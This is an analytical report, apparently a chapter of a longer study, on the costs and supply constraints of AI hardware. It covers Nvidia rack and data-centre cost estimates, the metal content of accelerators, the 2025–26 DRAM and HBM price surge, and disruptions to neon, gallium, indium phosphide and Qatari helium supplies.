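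Reports differ on whether the $2 million includes high-bandwidth memory. Mujtaba includes it, while Tom's Hardware counts only the CPUs' memory and the rack's flash storage. The Tom's Hardware reading makes more sense because accelerators come with high-bandwidth memory attached, so their price should already include it. Much of the increase also comes from the larger quantity of memory and storage. The new rack has 54 terabytes of CPU memory, up from 17 in the older GB200 rack, and at least $1 million of flash storage, compared with almost none in the GB200.

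The investment firm Bernstein considers Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack too low and puts the figure at $9.1 million. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein can reproduce the lower figure by pricing high-bandwidth memory at about $16.60 a gigabyte, but expects a price of $53 in 2027. Across the rack's 20.7 terabytes, that difference adds about $750,000, more than half of the gap between the two estimates.

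Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, argue that Nvidia's long-term contracts with memory makers will shield its customers from sudden price rises. They put Nvidia's price for CPU memory at $6.77 a gigabyte, against $8.70 for AMD and $10.63 on the general contract market. At those prices, 54 terabytes would cost Nvidia about $366,000 and a buyer on the general contract market about $574,000. Both could turn out to be right, because a contract protects the buyer only until it expires.

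### From the rack to the data centre

Bernstein put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre with Blackwell racks at about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). GPUs account for 39 per cent of this, networking about 13 per cent, CPUs about 3 per cent and storage no more than 1.5 per cent. Mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third, including about 6 per cent for generators and turbines, 5 per cent for transformers and 4 per cent for cooling.

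On Bernstein's figures, Nvidia's gross profit alone is about 29 per cent of the cost of the whole data centre, while memory makers and foundries such as TSMC each receive only 3 to 4 per cent. A component's cost share depends on what it is measured against. At late-2025 prices, high-bandwidth memory was nearly half the cost of making a B200, about 8 per cent of its selling price, and a still smaller share of the cost of the finished data centre.

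Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a higher total of $44 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches the servers. Computing equipment accounts for $30 billion, and the building, power equipment, labour and land for $14 billion. The total is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt when measured against all the power a site draws, including power for cooling. Nvidia has quoted $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks refers to later, more expensive generations of chips.

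Computing equipment is thus about two-thirds of the purchase price, but a larger share of the yearly cost because it wears out faster. In a separate model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI converts purchase prices into annual costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and networks and by 0.13 for buildings. Applying these factors to the $30 billion for equipment and $14 billion for buildings gives $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year, which raises the equipment's share to 80 per cent.

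Electricity is a modest expense by comparison. Epoch AI's assumptions about price and usage imply about $0.6 billion a year for the whole site, out of a total of $8.5 billion. The assumed life of the servers affects the total far more, since it is about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

### Switches and transceivers

In Bernstein's breakdown, network switches make up about 3 per cent of the data centre's cost. Network cards, copper cabling and data-processing units (chips that take network chores off the CPU) account for another 2 to 3 per cent each. That leaves between 1 and 4 per cent for the rest of the network, including optical transceivers. Consistent with this, Chu and colleagues calculate that switches with built-in optics cut spending on transceivers by about 75 per cent but barely reduce the cost of a whole cluster.

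Itemised costs for a single transceiver are mostly private, though SemiAnalysis, which published *Vera Rubin*, sells a component-by-component cost model of the Rubin rack that includes them. The technical description in *Vera Rubin* shows why some cheap parts are hard to replace. The rack's switch boards have 32 layers and need a special grade of glass cloth, or possibly quartz fibre, because ordinary board material weakens the fastest signals too much. Morgan Stanley puts the cost of all the rack's circuit boards at $116,730, more than three times the Blackwell figure but only 1.5 per cent of the total.

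### Robots

University projects give the most open accounts of humanoid costs, publishing parts lists so that others can build the same robot. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a robot about 0.6 metres tall with 30 powered joints. Its parts cost $6,000, with computers and motors making up 90 per cent of that. *Arcadian* (2026) presents a 1.11-metre robot for about $6,800. Its designers cut the load-bearing pieces from metal with a water jet, 3D-print most of the rest in plastic, and buy the remaining parts ready-made.

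These are small research machines, and the totals leave out the labour of building them. A full-size robot for factory work needs stronger joints, and its maker has to pay for assembly, testing and support. But a company that builds thousands of robots would pay less per motor than a laboratory that builds one.

The lists are least helpful on magnets because Arcadian's builders buy complete actuators, the units that move the joints, and the price of each actuator includes its magnets. Anyone estimating a robot's exposure to rare-earth prices has to assume the magnets' weight and value, so the estimates are rough.

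### The metals in each product

By weight, an accelerator module is mostly copper. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese-language AI models, estimated the metals behind its training runs from an earlier analysis of Nvidia's A100. It attributed a fraction of each chip's material to the runs, in proportion to how much of the chip's three-year working life they used. The total was 307 grams of copper, 10 of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. Copper outweighed silicon by about a hundred to one, and most of the copper was in the heat sink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip.

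Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, measured metal depletion by counting scarce metals more heavily than common ones. Even with this weighting, the dies and memory of a card like the B200 account for only about 0.3 per cent of its metal depletion on their figures, and the casing, heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all the rest. They also found that metal depletion per card stayed roughly constant from 2013 to 2025, but this is largely because their method gives every card the same casing, heat sink and board, based on one version of the A100.

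Precious metals appear in much smaller amounts. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum in accelerator circuit boards. An ordinary server contains about 1.2 grams of gold, mainly in connectors and boards, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025). Rubin also has a thin layer of gold on the chip's lid to stop the liquid metal in the cooling system from corroding the lid. *Expert Assessment* also finds 0.7 to 5 grams of rare earths in an ordinary server, all in the magnets of its hard disks. A server that uses flash memory for storage doesn't have those magnets.

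A finished product contains even less gallium. Some short-range transceivers use gallium arsenide lasers. A laser chip 0.3 millimetres square and 0.1 millimetres thick would contain about 0.02 milligrams of gallium, so a transceiver with eight of them would contain about 0.2 milligrams.

### If one metal cost ten times as much

Suppose the price of copper rises tenfold, from about $12 a kilogram to $120. The copper weights below are deliberately high assumptions. The $500 transceiver price is also an assumption, but the other two product costs come from the estimates above.

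| Product | Cost before | Copper | Added cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 accelerator | $6,400 | 2 kg | $216 | 3.4% |
| Optical transceiver | $500 | 50 g | $5.40 | 1.1% |
| Arcadian robot | $6,800 | 3 kg | $324 | 4.8% |

A customer who pays $35,000 for the accelerator would pay about 0.6 per cent more even if Nvidia passed on the whole increase. Even doubling the memory price would add almost seventeen times as much to the cost of the chip. The copper figures probably also overstate the lasting effect, since at $120 a kilogram engineers would soon switch to aluminium heat sinks where they could.

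A rise in the price of gold could matter more. If an accelerator contained as much gold as an ordinary server, a tenfold rise from an assumed $150 a gram would add $1,620 to its cost. That is 25 per cent of the manufacturing cost, but under 5 per cent of the selling price.

Magnet prices affect the robot most. Assuming a robot of Arcadian's size contains a kilogram of magnets at $100 a kilogram, a tenfold price rise would add $900, or 13 per cent, to its cost. With half a kilogram, it would add 7 per cent. Such an increase might delay some purchases, but motors and computers would still be the largest costs.

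Gallium's price has almost no effect on the cost of a $500 transceiver. At an assumed $2,000 a kilogram, the gallium in the transceiver's lasers costs 0.04 cents, and a tenfold price rise would add less than half a cent. Even if manufacturing wasted 99 per cent of the metal, the same rise would add only about 36 cents. But a maker that ran out of gallium would lose the whole $500 sale, so the calculation is nearly meaningless as a measure of what a shortage would cost.

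### Shortages that a parts list can't predict

A component's share of costs can reveal little about whether it will run short. In early 2024, advanced packaging made up about 19 per cent of the four designers' component costs, far less than memory. Yet packaging became the main limit on how many accelerators they could make. They were using 98 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS output by the end of that year, and Epoch AI estimates 99 per cent for the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC expanded, their share of its output fell to about 85 per cent and memory became the main shortage. Ranking components by cost in 2024 would therefore have identified memory as the greatest risk a year too early.

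Some essential inputs don't appear in a parts list. The helium that cools wafers leaves no trace in the finished chip, so a teardown or chemical analysis wouldn't find it. Its cost is included in the $17,000 that TSMC charges for a wafer.

The prices in a parts list also reflect normal supply conditions. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes another open-source robot, designed around widely available components, and reports that most of them arrive within a week in both the United States and China. But according to *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026), nobody currently produces humanoid actuators in the United States, even for robots that companies assemble there. If foreign deliveries stopped, an American laboratory would have no domestic supplier of these actuators.

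## Memory prices and shipments in 2025 and 2026

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the standard DRAM for PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Eight of these chips make 16 gigabytes, a typical amount for a laptop, so the chips for a laptop's memory went from about $70 to $384. Market research firms estimate memory revenue and shipments every quarter, so the shortage is a useful case for studying what happens to AI hardware when the supply of an essential component can't keep up with demand.

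### A year of rising prices

Memory prices began to rise in the first half of 2025, as manufacturers ended production of the older DDR4 and LPDDR4 chips, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. The increase then spread to all conventional DRAM (every type except HBM). In November, TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported that suppliers had almost run out of stock. Cloud companies were by then ordering large numbers of ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). They nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

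The increases slowed after that. The table gives TrendForce's revenue estimates. The figures for the last two quarters come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

| Quarter | World DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% |
| October to December 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
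| January to March 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81.0% |
| April to June 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| July to September 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

In the second quarter of 2025, the HBM3E used in most new accelerators cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). TrendForce expected that gap to narrow significantly in 2026, as DDR5 prices rose and HBM contract prices fell. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that average HBM prices fell and that SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, had signed long-term agreements before memory prices rose sharply. Epoch AI describes a spike in HBM prices in early 2026, but that description fits conventional DRAM much better. So accelerator makers were mostly paying less per gigabyte of HBM than before in the months when laptop memory prices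 were rising fastest. They will probably start paying more in 2027.

### How little shipments grew

Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 369 per cent, while bit shipments rose by only about 4 per cent. 조's *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* presents both figures as growth over the same period, which would mean that memory supply hardly responds to price at all.

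IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) specifies that the revenue figure compares the quarter with a year earlier, while the shipment figure compares it with the previous quarter. TrendForce's estimates support the revenue figure, since $192.6 billion is 365 per cent more than $41.4 billion.

Revenue and shipment figures for NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, cover matching periods. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue rose by around 400 per cent from a year earlier and bits shipped rose by 14 per cent, so the average price per bit must have risen by about 340 per cent. Dividing 14 by 340 gives a price elasticity of supply of roughly 0.04, meaning that a 1 per cent higher price went with only 0.04 per cent more supply.

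The full-year growth figure for DRAM shipments is missing, so the table uses three assumed values: Counterpoint's quarterly figure treated as annual, the NAND figure, and the 26 per cent growth in DRAM output that Counterpoint forecast for 2026, as reported in PC Gamer's *There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half*.

| Assumed growth in DRAM shipments | Implied rise in average price | Supply elasticity |
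|---|---|---|
| 4% | 351% | 0.01 |
| 14% | 311% | 0.05 |
| 26% | 272% | 0.10 |

The lower rows assume up to ten times as much responsiveness as the first, but supply is very inelastic in every row. The true figure may be closer to the first row's. At the end of 2025, Samsung's and SK Hynix's shipments were growing by only a few per cent a quarter and Micron's were shrinking, so growth would have had to accelerate sharply to reach 26 per cent by the following autumn.

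None of these is a clean measurement of elasticity, which should compare how much suppliers offer at two prices with all else unchanged. Memory makers were also moving to finer manufacturing processes, which produce more bits per wafer, and would have done so anyway. Some of the increase in average price comes from a shift toward more expensive products, such as flash drives for servers. A year is also too short for suppliers to build factories, which is their main response to higher prices.

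### Why the factories couldn't make more

HBM uses much more factory capacity per bit than conventional DRAM. Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told Mint that for each extra bit of HBM it makes, the company gives up three bits of conventional memory. A Samsung executive has said that HBM could make up nearly 30 per cent of DRAM production in 2027, compared with 20 per cent in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. If those shares refer to factory capacity, the shift alone would cut conventional DRAM output by an eighth and total bits by almost 8 per cent. Memory makers could therefore ship fewer bits overall even while running every factory at full capacity and selling more to AI companies.

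Buyers have few other suppliers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. The next largest maker, China's CXMT, had 9 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and American lawmakers have objected to US companies buying from it. Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reports that makers moved some flash production to DRAM because DRAM was more profitable. However, flash was also running short.

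New memory factories take years to build. Avril Wu, an analyst at TrendForce, told Mint in early 2026 that the wafers then in production came from investments made three or four years earlier. Those investments date from around the memory slump of 2023, when makers had little reason to expand. Samsung slowed construction of a new factory during the slump and hurried to finish it only in late 2025. We can't tell from one factory how much of the shortage came from such cuts, and even a maker with normal investment plans in 2023 probably wouldn't have planned for the demand of 2026. Analysts were still expecting electricity to be the main limit on AI data centres in 2026, and few were worried about memory.

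### Prepayments and the date of relief

Memory makers are now expanding quickly. Micron expects its first new factory in Idaho to produce wafers in mid-2027, and has broken ground on a group of factories in New York State that it expects to cost $100 billion over twenty years. Wu expects new factories to make little difference to supply before 2028, and Counterpoint expects most of the large ones to start production in 2028. Until then, growth in the number of bits produced will come mainly from finer manufacturing processes in existing factories.

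Customers are taking on some of the risk of another slump. Micron has signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which a customer must pay for an agreed amount of memory even if it no longer wants it. The company expects these agreements, backed by $32 billion in customer commitments, to cover more than 35 per cent of its revenue through 2030. KB Securities, a Korean investment firm, estimates that Samsung has sold almost 80 per cent of its 2027 memory output. Because such contracts make a slump less risky for memory makers, they can start building sooner. Many long-term agreements also cap prices. TrendForce estimates that these caps cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, which is one reason it expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by only 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026.

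Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary widely, and the sellers' are the latest. SK Hynix says it will last through 2030, while Micron says only that 2027 and 2028 will be tighter than 2026. Both companies profit when customers believe this and sign long contracts. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new supply to end the boom in late 2027 or 2028, as it did in earlier booms. In TrendForce's main forecast, contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In TrendForce's pessimistic forecast, they fall from the last quarter of 2027.

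Anonymous industry sources expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). A fall of that size in total output is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments will keep growing. A fall in supply to customers outside the data-centre business would be more plausible, since 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that makers are moving capacity from PC and phone memory to servers.

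### What dearer memory adds to a B200

Counterpoint expects the price of HBM4, the newest generation, to approach $4 a gigabit, or $32 a gigabyte. Nvidia's B200 uses the older HBM3E, but it's a convenient example because its costs are relatively well known. Epoch AI's estimate of about $6,400 assumes that memory costs roughly $15 a gigabyte. At $32:

192 gigabytes × ($32 − $15) = $3,264

If a fifth of packages fail testing, as in the earlier example, the increase is about $4,100 per chip sold. That raises the manufacturing cost by 64 per cent, to around $10,500.

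The chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000, so passing on the $4,100 increase with no markup would raise its price by 10 to 14 per cent. If Nvidia absorbed the increase and sold the chip for $35,000, its gross margin would still be about 70 per cent, and it would have a strong incentive to make as many chips as it could get memory for.

Four dollars a gigabit may be too low a price for HBM. A factory that gives up three bits of conventional DRAM to make one bit of HBM needs roughly three times the price per bit to earn the same revenue. With the average DRAM price at $1.90 a gigabit, HBM would have to sell for about $5.70, or $46 a gigabyte, before counting the extra cost of stacking it. Bernstein's forecast for 2027 is similar, at $53 a gigabyte. At that price, the B200 would cost about $9,100 more to make, an increase equal to a quarter of its selling price.

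High prices for ordinary memory can also limit the supply of accelerators. When DDR5 earns more per wafer than HBM, makers have an incentive to switch capacity back to DDR5. Counterpoint said in early 2026 that suppliers were doing so, according to PC Gamer. AI companies then have to pay more for HBM to keep the capacity they already use. Micron has already sold 75 per cent of its 2027 HBM output, at what its chief executive calls much higher prices than in 2026.

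### Phones and PCs

Higher memory prices hurt a laptop maker much more than Nvidia. If the maker paid the full contract price for 16 gigabytes of DDR5 both before and after the increase, its cost went up by about $314, or 35 per cent of the price of a $900 laptop. Laptop margins are thin, so the maker has to charge more, fit less memory or sell fewer machines.

PC shipments fell by 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to 62.7 million from 78.5 million a year earlier, according to IDC. Smartphone shipments also fell by 20 per cent, to their lowest for a third quarter since 2012, and Counterpoint estimates that retail phone prices rose by around 20 per cent for the year. At the start of 2026, IDC's worst-case forecast for the whole year was a fall of nearly 9 per cent for PCs and 5 per cent for phones. Samsung, which sells both memory and phones, made a record operating profit of about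 $80 billion in the quarter, but its mobile and network division made a loss that it blamed on memory costs.

Accelerator makers did far better, though nobody publishes an exact count of accelerators to compare with phone and PC shipments. HBM volume is a reasonable proxy because AI chips used over 90 per cent of HBM in 2025. Counterpoint estimates that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Volume therefore also nearly doubled if the average price was no higher than a year before, or rose by about two-thirds if the price was up 20 per cent. Part of that growth came from fitting more memory to each chip, so the number of accelerators probably grew less than HBM volume.

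The shortage may have held back accelerators too. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers almost tripled their spending on HBM in 2025, from about $11 billion to about $31 billion. Growth appears to have slowed since then. That is consistent with memory holding back an industry that wanted to grow faster, but it may also reflect export controls, which gave the four a one-time gain in 2025 by shutting Chinese customers out of the HBM market. Wu also warned that some new AI data centres might have to open with less memory than planned and add the rest later.

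Memory makers may not be able to divert much more DRAM from PCs. At 16 gigabytes each, the 15.8 million fewer PCs sold that quarter would have used about 250 million gigabytes. Counterpoint's revenue and average price imply that makers shipped about 13 billion gigabytes of DRAM in the quarter, so the fall in PC sales freed only about 2 per cent of the total. If each gigabyte of HBM takes the capacity for three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, the freed capacity would supply around 290,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. The PCs that did ship, also at 16 gigabytes each, used less than 8 per cent of the world's DRAM.

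Engadget reports that AI data centres will use roughly 70 per cent of the world's DRAM in 2026. Mint cites TrendForce for a different claim, that data centres of all kinds will use more than 70 per cent of high-end memory. If Engadget's figure is right, AI companies already take so much of the supply that they can't keep getting more for long by outbidding other buyers, and more memory for AI will have to come mostly from new capacity.

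### Whether AI demand caused the price rise

The increase in memory prices comes almost entirely from buyers outbidding each other for scarce supply, rather than from higher production costs. The cost of making a bit of DRAM has kept falling, according to TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026), and Micron's gross margin reached 86.8 per cent in its fiscal fourth quarter.

The shortage had several causes besides AI. The first price rises followed the end of older product lines, the slump of 2023 discouraged investment, and buyers who feared running out ordered early. There were also only three large suppliers, which probably made it easier for them to hold out for higher prices. But these causes explain the short supply better than the large growth in demand. Cloud companies drove the big price increases of late 2025 and 2026 by accepting higher prices to secure memory, and other buyers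 had to do the same.

Conventional DRAM rose more in price than the HBM used in accelerators. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks and need more work from ordinary processors (CPUs). It finds that AI data centres have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, and each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has nearly three times as much DRAM as in the previous generation. The same companies are therefore competing for both kinds of memory.

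Shipment volumes also suggest that demand was the main cause of the price rise. A cut in supply should have reduced total shipments, but they rose slightly, and shipments to AI customers rose a lot. The high price is therefore largely a result of AI's rapid growth. A fivefold price rise does not imply an equally large constraint on AI hardware, or that AI hardware grew slowly in the years when memory was most expensive.

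High memory prices are still a burden on buyers. World spending on DRAM was about $150 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If data centres paid 70 per cent of that increase, they spent over $100 billion more, much of it on memory they could have bought far more cheaply in 2025. Contract caps make the true amount uncertain, but it is large even compared with the hyperscalers' capital budgets. A company with a fixed budget has to buy fewer servers. The industry as a whole loses fewer accelerators than the extra spending would imply, because without more HBM the same money couldn't have bought many more. Some of the extra spending also funds the factories that will eventually end the shortage.

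A fall in memory prices could be equally misleading. TrendForce forecasts cheaper DRAM in 2028, partly because of new factories and partly because it expects server shipments to grow more slowly. It cites limits on electricity, tighter American policy on data centres and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less to neoclouds. If those factors bring prices down, memory will be cheap because AI companies are building less.

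## Interrupted supplies of gases and metals for chips and optical networks

Memory ran short in 2026 mainly because AI companies wanted so much of it, so it is hard to tell how much hardware they went without because of the shortage. Wars and export bans provide clearer evidence because they remove part of a material's supply for reasons that have little to do with demand for chips. If chip output then falls, the missing material is the likely cause. There have been at least four such natural experiments since 2022, involving neon, a group of minor metals, indium phosphide and helium. The useful facts in each case are how much of the supply disappeared, what happened to the price, how users coped, and whether they made less hardware.

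### Neon in 2022

Chipmakers print most of a chip's layers with deep-ultraviolet lasers, and neon makes up nearly all of the gas inside those lasers. Before 2022, Russian steel plants collected crude neon as a by-product, and two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified it. Together they supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both companies stopped work soon after Russia invaded, and neon spot prices rose several-fold.

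Chip output didn't visibly suffer. World chip sales reached a record of about $574 billion in 2022. They weakened late in the year, but so did demand for phones and PCs. Chipmakers had stocks, and the industry had experience from 2014, when neon prices jumped after Russia seized Crimea and laser makers worked out how to run their machines on less gas. The 2022 shortage pushed South Korea to find more suppliers and to produce such gases at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. By that autumn, SK Hynix was getting about 40 per cent of its neon from a Korean producer.

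Lost neon supply is easier to replace than lost helium supply, because almost any large air-separation plant can collect neon from the air once it has the equipment, while helium comes from a small number of gas fields.

### Gallium, germanium and antimony

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and for antimony, which is used in flame retardants for circuit boards, among other things, in September 2024. In December 2024 it banned sales of all three to the United States. China refines nearly all of the world's new gallium, more than half of its germanium and about half of its antimony. The ban therefore removed America's main direct source of the metals, but China kept exporting them to most other countries under licence.

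Outside China, gallium and germanium prices more than doubled, and antimony prices more than tripled in 2024 alone. Prices inside China stayed much lower, so traders could make a good profit by sending metal to America through a third country. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico surged in early 2025, though neither country mines much of it.

AI hardware makers were probably among the users least at risk because they need so little metal. A transceiver's lasers contain about 0.2 milligrams of gallium, on the earlier estimate. Even if the factory wastes 99 per cent of the metal, one kilogram is enough for 50,000 transceivers, so a laser maker could store years of supply in a small room. Fibre makers are more exposed, since optical fibre is one of the largest uses of germanium. But sales of AI networking equipment kept growing throughout the ban, so any loss of output must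 have been small compared with growth in demand.

The ban lasted only eleven months, so it did not show what happens when stocks run out. China suspended it for a year in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced a further suspension, from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). American buyers can now count on supply for two months instead of a year, which gives them good reason to stock up while the metal is available.

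### Indium phosphide

In February 2025 China extended its export licensing to indium phosphide. Manufacturers grow the lasers for longer optical links on thin wafers of this crystal. Most of the wafers come from Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals of Japan and from AXT, an American company that makes its wafers in Beijing and has about a third of the market. Chinese officials could therefore hold up a large part of world supply by delaying licenses, even if AXT's factory was working normally.

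Permit delays held up indium phosphide shipments for a while. AXT reported only $3.6 million of indium phosphide sales in the second quarter of 2025, then $13.1 million in the third as permits came through. In the fourth quarter it missed its revenue forecast because it received fewer permits than it expected. Buyers negotiate wafer prices privately, so the effect on price is unclear.

Lumentum, a large maker of indium phosphide lasers, reported that its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that it was short of factory capacity for lasers. This suggests that AXT's customers had wafers in reserve, since laser output should otherwise have swung with the permits, but the evidence is indirect because Lumentum's revenue includes other products. Still, indium phosphide is the material for which a Chinese control has come closest to slowing AI networks.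 A year-long refusal would be much harder to withstand than a permit that arrived a quarter late, because the two Japanese suppliers would need time to add furnaces.

### What helium does in a chip factory

The helium shortage of 2026 has been a much larger test. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists four main uses of the gas in chipmaking. Helium cools the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features, and it cools wafers while other machines fire ions into them. It also carries reactive chemicals into the chambers where thin films form on the wafer. Engineers use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment, since its atoms slip through holes too small for other gases.

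Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in his factory use helium, in hundreds of steps. He said in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that the factory would have to shut down without it. A factory that still gets 80 per cent of its usual amount, however, can offset some of the shortfall by capturing and reusing the gas and cutting waste.

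AI data centres also depend on helium for their hard disks. Most disks of 10 terabytes or more contain it, because the platters meet less drag in helium than in air. By early 2026, Western Digital had sold all the hard disks it could make that year, and prices had risen by an average of 46 per cent since September 2025. Most of that increase came before the war, so a helium shortage can't have caused it, but a shortage could raise prices further.

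### The loss at Ras Laffan

Qatar produced about 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world's 190 million. It all came from Ras Laffan, an industrial city on the coast where plants separate helium from natural gas.

QatarEnergy stopped making liquefied natural gas (LNG) and "associated products", which include helium, on 2 March 2026, after a drone attack that day, according to a company statement reported in S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). It publicly declared force majeure, which frees a seller from its contracts because of events beyond its control, on 4 March, according to Arab News' *QatarEnergy announces force majeure following Iran attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware dates the first strikes on Ras Laffan to 28 February in one article and 2 March in another, and gives both 2 March and 4 March for force majeure. These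 dates probably conflict because the war began on 28 February and because some customers had already received force majeure notices by 3 March, as Argus Media's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to some LNG buyers* (2026) reports.

A second attack caused lasting damage. Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan on 18 and 19 March and damaged two of its 14 LNG units, and QatarEnergy expects repairs to take three to five years, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). The strikes led to a further declaration of force majeure on some long-term contracts.

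The lasting damage to helium supply is much smaller than the headlines suggested. A QatarEnergy statement carried by The Peninsula puts it at about 14 per cent of Qatar's helium exports. QFC's *Helium under pressure* puts it at 309.54 million cubic feet a year (about 9 million cubic metres), or less than 5 per cent of world production. The rest of the loss came from idle plants and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf.

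The helium market also had some spare supply when the war began. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts supply at the start of 2026 at about 184 million cubic metres a year and demand at about 170 million. The chip industry uses a fifth of the world's helium, according to the Compressed Gas Association, cited in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*, so it needs about 34 million cubic metres a year. The table uses these figures to show how much other users would have to cut their consumption if chipmakers received their full 34 million. It leaves out stocks and any growth in demand.

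| Situation | Helium available, million cubic metres a year | Cut for other users |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 184 | none |
| Strait open, damaged units still out | 175 | none |
| All Qatari helium missing | 121 | 36% |
| Half of world supply missing | 92 | 57% |

Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened, which fits the second row. In the third row, there is still more than three times as much helium as chipmakers need, but they can use it only if they can get it to their factories and trust its purity.

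For a time, conditions were close to those in the last row. Russia restricted its helium exports from April, and Gasworld's *Supply chain lessons from helium's latest shock* puts the combined temporary loss at roughly half of world supply. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a truce, and the strait seemed likely to reopen. QatarEnergy was then ready to restart its undamaged LNG units within a month, according to a source in gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But a Qatari tanker came under attack on 7 July, and American strikes on Iran resumed that night. On 10 July, China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last.

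### Who depended on Qatar

The two main centres of chipmaking in Asia bought most of their helium from Qatar. South Korea got 64.7 per cent of its helium imports from there in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88 per cent of its rare gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Tom's Hardware calls South Korea by far the most exposed country, while Hsiao says it is Taiwan. These figures suggest Hsiao is probably right, though Taiwan's figure covers other gases besides helium.

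Taiwan and South Korea together have 36 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity and an even larger share of AI hardware. TSMC makes most of its processor dies in Taiwan, while Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their HBM in South Korea. Few single strikes outside East Asia could disrupt the supply of AI chips as much as one on Ras Laffan.

Chip factories cannot easily switch helium suppliers. They need extremely pure helium, and Rich Brooke, a former executive of the gas company Air Liquide, told CBS News that they have traditionally had only two qualified sources, Qatar and ExxonMobil in the United States. Liquid helium is also shipped in special insulated containers, and about 200 of them were reportedly stuck near the strait in March. Kornbluth warned that month that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move their equipment and requalify suppliers,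 which could take months even if Qatar restarted.

### The price, and what rationing did instead

Helium's price is a poor measure of the shortage. Most buyers have long-term contracts, so the spot price covers only a small part of the trade. Anish Kapadia of the research firm AKAP Energy saw early spot prices rise by about 50 per cent, according to Gas Processing News' *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* (2026). By October the spot price had tripled. Delivered prices, which include contracts, move more slowly. An analyst in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* expected a 30-day outage to raise them by 10 to 20 per cent.
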